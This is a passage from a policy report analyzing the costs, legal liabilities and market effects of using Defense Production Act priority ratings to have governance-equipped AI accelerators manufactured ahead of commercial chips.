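More than 150 companies and other organizations replied, including TSMC, which withheld data on individual customers. Commerce reported in January 2022 that the typical chip user's inventory of key chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5, and that the main bottleneck was a lack of wafer capacity. Factories were already running at more than 90% of capacity, so a rating could have changed who got chips but could hardly have increased the supply. The administration put its main effort into the subsidies that became the CHIPS Act, which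 Congress passed that summer.

The carmakers' trade association asked the government to set aside part of any new subsidized capacity for automotive chips. In May 2021, a coalition of chipmakers and large customers, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged the government to stay out of the immediate shortage and let industry correct it. The coalition opposed short-term intervention in general, which would have included ratings. Its members had an interest in the outcome, because any wafers that officials gave to carmakers would have come from other customers' orders. But they also had a practical argument. Chips take months to make, and customers often order more than they need during a shortage, so officials might shift production toward demand that had disappeared by the time the chips arrived.

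The episode shows that a request without legal force can change production in Taiwan. But this request was easy to grant, because carmakers accounted for only about 4% of TSMC's revenue in 2021 and wanted chips they already used, mostly made on older processes. A large program for governance-equipped accelerators would compete for capacity with the AI companies that are now among TSMC's most valuable customers. Those companies would probably oppose ratings at least as strongly as Apple and its allies opposed intervention in 2021.

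The information request would be easier to repeat for governance-equipped chips, because Commerce could ask companies about packaging and memory bookings long before any such chip was ready. Companies abroad might again withhold their customers' details.

### The munitions memorandum of June 2026

President Trump's memorandum of June 11, 2026, on munitions is the most recent prominent use of the Act in a capacity shortage, and it doesn't mention priority ratings. Trump found that limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and long lead times may impair the supply of missiles and other munitions. He authorized the Secretary of War to arrange voluntary agreements with industry under section 708, which provides an antitrust defense (Federal Register, 2026).

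Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial base policy, said the agreements would let companies work together on supply problems and "essentially collude" (Roque, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, 2026). The companies could discuss materials, electronics, engineering and how to qualify new parts (Edwards, *Michael Cadenazzi*, 2026). Cadenazzi hopes this will help increase production capacity for scarce components such as solid rocket motors.

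According to documents the Pentagon gave GAO, it already puts ratings on all its procurement contracts, so it had little to gain from adding them. Missile makers were already entitled to priority over commercial customers, but they still couldn't get enough rocket motors. When most of an industry's work is for the military, a rating has few commercial orders to displace.

Nearly all AI chip production, by contrast, is commercial, so a first rated order would move ahead of plenty of other work. If governance-equipped accelerators later filled most of the production lines, each new rating would accomplish less, and the program would need more capacity, as the munitions makers do now.

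Voluntary agreements take time to set up. The Federal Emergency Management Agency created one for medical supplies in August 2020, five months after the pandemic response began, and published its first plan under it that December. That pace would be slow in an emergency, but designing a chip takes much longer, so officials could negotiate an agreement on sharing memory and packaging while engineers were still working on the accelerator.

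## What would displacing commercial chips cost, and who would pay?

If a rated order for one million governance-equipped accelerators displaced one million ordinary ones, the loss would be between $3 billion and $70 billion. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear how soon factories could make the displaced chips. If the new chips instead replaced ordinary versions of the same product for the same buyers, the loss would be roughly $0.4 billion to $10 billion. Customers who had to wait probably could not recover their losses from the supplier or the government.

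### How to count the cost

The cost is the value of the displaced chips, less whatever value returns when factories make them later, plus the disruption of rescheduling:

C = N × v × (1 − r) + D

N is the number of displaced accelerators, v is the value of each, r is the share of that value recovered later, and D is the cost of disruptions such as empty data centers.

The number of commercial chips displaced depends on the scarcest component, which is currently high-bandwidth memory. A governance-equipped accelerator with eight memory stacks displaces about one ordinary accelerator with eight stacks. If each governance-equipped accelerator used six stacks instead, a million of them would displace only 750,000 ordinary ones.

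Using wafer prices would make v misleadingly low, because each wafer supplies the dies for about 22 accelerators, which sell for far more than the wafer. TrendForce (2025) reported that estimates for a 3 nm wafer ranged from about $20,000 to $27,000, before the average price increases of 3% to 5% that TSMC planned for its advanced processes in 2026. Without those increases, the roughly 45,000 wafers in the order would cost $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion.

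Nvidia sells many of its accelerators in racks, cabinets that hold 72 of them along with other processors, memory and networking. Analysts put the newest kind, a Rubin rack, at about $9.1 million, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. That includes about $55,000 for each accelerator and $15,000 for its high-bandwidth memory, or $70,000 together.

A rack of the older Blackwell Ultra (B300) accelerators costs about $4 million, according to *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026). If accelerators and their memory make up about 55% of that price, as they do for a Rubin rack, each B300 costs roughly $30,000. One million displaced accelerators would therefore be worth $30 billion to $70 billion, at least 25 times the price of the wafers.

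These are 2026 prices, and a program that started production in 2028 would displace newer chips. *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes a rack that costs more than twice as much as the Rubin rack but is also much more powerful.

### A short delay or a permanent loss

An accelerator that arrives late is worth less because newer chips keep making computing cheaper. Nobody knows exactly how fast the value falls. Bernstein, the research firm behind the Rubin estimates, assumes that owners write off their equipment over six years, or about 17% of the original price a year. Nvidia's figures suggest a much faster decline. The company says a Rubin rack produces AI output at about a tenth of the cost of a first-generation Blackwell rack (Hsiao 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). But Nvidia has a commercial interest in that comparison,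 and the rack prices above imply that Rubin delivers only about 1.5 times as much raw arithmetic per dollar.

The table assumes that an accelerator's value falls 30% a year.

| When factories make the missing chips | Share of value lost | Loss at $30,000 each | Loss at $70,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter late | 8.5% | $2.6 billion | $6 billion |
| One year late | 30% | $9 billion | $21 billion |
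| Two years late | 51% | $15 billion | $36 billion |
| Never | 100% | $30 billion | $70 billion |

A permanent loss would cost almost twelve times as much as a one-quarter delay. The cost also varies by a factor of 2.3 depending on the accelerator's price, but the wafer price hardly affects it. How fast the chips lose value matters most for short delays. A one-quarter delay would cost $1.2 billion to $2.8 billion if their value fell 15% a year, and $4.8 billion to $11 billion if it fell 50%.

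A quarter may be optimistic, because factories can catch up only when they have spare capacity. If the order takes a month of the world's memory output and every later delivery slips by a month, no buyer waits long, but the industry stays a million accelerators short until production overtakes demand.

TSMC can't say when that will be. In October, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). More 3 nm capacity is due in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 and at another factory in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2028 (张, *台积电法说会*). Memory could stay scarce until 2030. For an order placed in 2027, a delay of a year or two therefore seems more realistic than one of three months. That longer delay would put the loss between $9 billion and $36 billion.

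Disruption to data centers would add to this cost. If the displaced chips were Rubins, they would have filled almost 14,000 racks. By Bernstein's estimates, those racks need about 3.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity, with buildings and power equipment worth around $59 billion. If all that capacity stood empty and its owners paid 8% a year for their capital, the financing alone would cost about $1.2 billion a quarter. With enough notice, the owners could postpone construction or install older chips.

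Some buyers might lose little or nothing if their chips arrive late. Hsiao reports that Nvidia now describes electricity, rather than silicon, as the scarce resource, and a data-center company still waiting for its grid connection has no power to run new chips.

### When the new chips replace ordinary ones

If Nvidia added governance features to its next accelerator and sold it to the customers who would have bought the ordinary version, those customers would still get a million accelerators and would lose only what the features took away. The table leaves out the one-time cost of designing the features.

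| Change | Assumption | Cost for one million accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Extra die area | Dies 5% larger, so 2,200 more wafers | $44–59 million |
| Lower yield | 65% of dies work instead of 70%, so 3,400 more wafers | $68–92 million |
| Lower performance | 1% to 5% less useful work | $0.3–3.5 billion |
| Later launch | Up to one quarter | $0–6 billion |

Extra silicon is a small part of the total cost as long as TSMC has wafers to spare. If wafer supply limited production, each extra wafer would mean 22 fewer accelerators, together worth $700,000 to $1.6 million, and the two smallest items in the table would together cost billions.

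The launch date matters most, and designers have some control over it. If they build the features into a generation that is already planned, the launch may not slip. Reopening a finished design to add a metering block could easily delay the launch by three months or more.

Buyers might also value the chips less for reasons other than speed. A cloud company might worry that a licensing feature would shut down its data center by mistake, or that inspectors would learn about its customers. If such worries reduced what buyers would pay by 5%, that would cost another $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion.

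### Private losses and losses to the economy

A chip designer can lose far more than the economy does. Suppose a start-up's rated order takes the memory for a million accelerators that Nvidia would have sold at $50,000 each. Nvidia would lose $50 billion in sales and, at the 74.8% gross margin it reported for the quarter that ended in October, roughly $37 billion in gross profit. That is nearly half of its $77.5 billion in operating income for that quarter. But the start-up would make its own profit by selling a million accelerators to the government, which means much of the profit would move from Nvidia to the start-up.

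The economy loses the work that the ordinary accelerators would have done. Buyers were willing to pay at least $50 billion for that work, and many would have paid more in a shortage. They keep that money, but taxpayers spend a similar sum on the governance-equipped chips. Adding the government's bill to the value of the lost chips would count the same factory capacity twice.

The cost also depends on what the government does with its accelerators. If it leases them to data-center companies, roughly the same amount of computing reaches the market, and the loss shrinks toward the figures for replacement chips. If it stores them until a treaty takes effect, the economy loses the full value of the displaced chips, and the stored ones become outdated.

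### Who would wait, and who would pay

TSMC would lose the least. It would sell about as many wafers as before, at about the same price, and keep a gross margin of around 66%. In Arizona, section 707 of the Defense Production Act would stop TSMC from charging extra for the rated wafers, so it would have to pay for rearranging its schedule itself.

If Nvidia filled the order from supply it had already booked, it would sell about as many accelerators as before, and its other customers would wait longer. If another designer got the memory, Nvidia could be left paying for dies and circuit boards that it had ordered to match that memory and would now have to store. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

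The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-center products that quarter. Smaller AI clouds, manufacturers and other businesses bought $47.5 billion. Nvidia would be tempted to make the smaller customers wait, because hyperscalers can threaten to switch to their own chips. A small AI cloud can't make that threat, and if it has borrowed to build a data center, it owes interest whether or not the accelerators arrive. The result could resemble the Tepezza shortage, with one customer bearing most of the loss.

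Phone buyers would notice little as long as memory supply limits accelerator production. Governance-equipped accelerators would use wafers that ordinary accelerators no longer needed, so total wafer demand would barely change. If wafers were the limit, the effect could be large. With 100 mm² processors and an 85% yield, 45,000 wafers would produce about 24 million phone processors. At $800 per phone, losing those processors would delay almost $20 billion in sales. Chip shortages also delayed car sales in 2021, but an accelerator order would affect carmakers less because they buy mostly older chips.

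Phone buyers may be more exposed to a memory shortage. A Rubin rack contains about $800,000 of LPDDR5X, a type of memory that phones also use, and Bernstein warns that it could become the next bottleneck. Memory makers would profit from a shortage. Bernstein expects the price of HBM4, the high-bandwidth memory in Rubin, to rise from about $16.60 per gigabyte to about $53 in 2027. At the higher price, HBM4 for a million accelerators would cost around $15 billion, and other buyers would bid for the remaining supply.

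### When a supplier breaks a contract to comply

Under section 707 of the Defense Production Act, companies are not liable for damages caused by complying with it, so an Arizona factory that delivered a customer's wafers three months late because of a rated order would owe the customer nothing for the delay.

The leading case on the scope of this protection is *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation*, decided by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in 1976. Eastern had ordered nearly 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft for about half a billion dollars, and 90 of them arrived an average of 80 days late. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. Douglas blamed the Vietnam War. Suppliers had put military orders ahead of its engines and landing gear, often because officials had asked them to informally rather than in writing.

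The trial judge had allowed only formal written orders as an excuse. The appeals court sent the case back for a new trial, holding that section 707 and the contract's excusable-delay clause both covered delays caused by a concerted government policy of informal pressure. Suppliers knew that a formal directive would follow if they refused, and the judges saw no reason to reward a company for holding out until one arrived.

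An American chip company could therefore probably rely on the protection if Commerce officials pressed it to prioritize governance-equipped accelerators without rating the order. A single friendly request might not be enough, because the Vietnam policy was public, organized and backed by a real threat of compulsion.

The supplier must also show that the government's priority caused the delay. Eastern argued that bad management at Douglas was the cause, and the appeals court left that dispute to a jury. A chip designer whose product was already late couldn't blame the whole delay on a rated order that arrived afterward. LexBlog similarly advises contractors that filling a rated order excuses a breach only when the order caused it.

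Customers might also object to how the factory shared out the delay. The Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law that nearly every state has adopted, requires a seller who can fill only part of its orders to divide its output fairly and reasonably among customers. A start-up that lost all its wafers while Apple lost none could argue that the rated order made some delay unavoidable but didn't force the factory to choose the start-up. The factory would answer that section 707 covers indirect results too. The Eastern decision doesn't settle this.

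Companies that cooperate through a section 708 voluntary agreement get narrower protection from contract claims than companies filling rated orders. The protection applies only if the cooperation was the predominant cause of the breach and took place during an emergency, and the company must still do what it can to limit the customer's losses. A memory maker asked to share its output voluntarily might therefore prefer a rated order.

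### Could a displaced customer claim compensation?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court rejected a claim much like the one a displaced chip buyer would make. Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. During World War I, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire plate output for a year, and Omnia lost its expected profit. The Court held that the government had frustrated Omnia's contract without taking it, and so owed Omnia nothing.

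A customer with a property right would have a better case. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the government diverted water at Niagara Falls to generate electricity for the First World War, which forced a paper mill to shut down. The paper company owned a right to draw that water, which state law treated as real estate, and the Court ordered compensation. A chip company might make a similar argument if officials diverted memory stacks it already owned or took over machines it had installed on a packaging line. A prepaid place in a factory's queue is only a contract right, even if the customer paid billions for it.

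A commercial customer could still be displaced even if its own order were rated. During the Vietnam War, orders for commercial jets carried the same DO rating as orders for military aircraft, yet the military's orders went first. The Fifth Circuit held that the rating was a tool of defense policy and "not a right which ran to the parties".

Even a successful claimant would have to prove its losses. Eastern's expert estimated that the late jets had cost the airline $23.4 million in profit, while the manufacturer's expert thought the delays had saved Eastern at least $1.3 million. A data-center company would face the same dispute, because while it waits for an accelerator it saves on electricity, and it may be able to buy a better model.

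The Act provides no compensation for displaced customers, but the government could pay buyers to give up their places. If a one-quarter delay causes a loss of 8.5%, the average buyer would want about $2,600 to $6,000 per accelerator. Buyers still waiting for electricity might accept much less, so an auction would tend to select the customers who mind waiting least. A supplier choosing whom to delay under a rated order has little reason to look for them. Payments would also work in Taiwan and South Korea, where ratings have no force. But they would appear in the federal budget, while a rating leaves the cost with customers who may never learn exactly why their chips were late.

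### Hoarding and moving orders offshore

Companies would start to protect themselves as soon as they expected ratings, most obviously by ordering early and ordering too much. This would worsen the shortage before the first rated order arrived. Section 102 of the Act prohibits hoarding, but only of materials that the President has publicly designated as scarce, and a company may still hold what its business reasonably demands. That could be a great deal for Nvidia, whose revenue doubled in a year. Because the section covers materials, it would apply more easily to stockpiled memory stacks than to a large booking for future production.

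Customers could also avoid American factories. Suppose a designer sees a 10% chance that a rated order will delay its Arizona chips by a quarter. The expected loss is 0.85% of an accelerator's value, or about $260 to $600. The wafer for each accelerator costs about $900 to $1,200, so the designer could pay between a fifth and two-thirds more for wafers made in Taiwan and break even. TSMC's overseas factories already cost more to run, so even a modest fear of ratings would make Arizona wafers harder to sell.

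Several things would limit this effect. Taiwan faces larger risks, including a Chinese attack and American tariffs. An American designer might gain nothing by moving its orders there, because the American government can probably make it redirect any capacity it has booked in Taiwan. Few customers could leave TSMC altogether, because its 3 nm to 5 nm processes face limited competition from Samsung and none from Intel, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*. Officials could also reduce the fear by announcing a ceiling on rated orders, such as 5% of any factory's monthly output, and keeping to it.

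Ratings should harm investment less than requisitioning would, because the supplier still earns its normal price. A large government order could even encourage memory makers to expand if they believed it would last.

### Is slower commercial AI growth a benefit?

Many supporters of an AI agreement want commercial AI to advance more slowly, so they might count the displaced accelerators as a gain. If an AI catastrophe would destroy at least a year of world output, around $120 trillion, then lowering its probability by 0.03 to 0.06 percentage points would make up for permanently losing $30 billion to $70 billion in chips. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may find a reduction of that size plausible, but someone who thinks the risk is negligible will count the lost chips only as a cost.

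But a rated order probably wouldn't slow dangerous AI development much. A million accelerators is about 5% of the world's stock of frontier AI chips. If the government leased the new chips to AI companies, development would hardly slow. If it stored them, the industry would lose roughly a month or two of chip production.

The shortage might not affect the most dangerous work, because the leading AI companies can outbid almost everyone for the remaining chips. Universities, hospitals and start-ups would probably lose a larger share of their computing power than the companies training the largest models. An agreement that directly limited large training runs would slow those companies without taking chips from anyone else.
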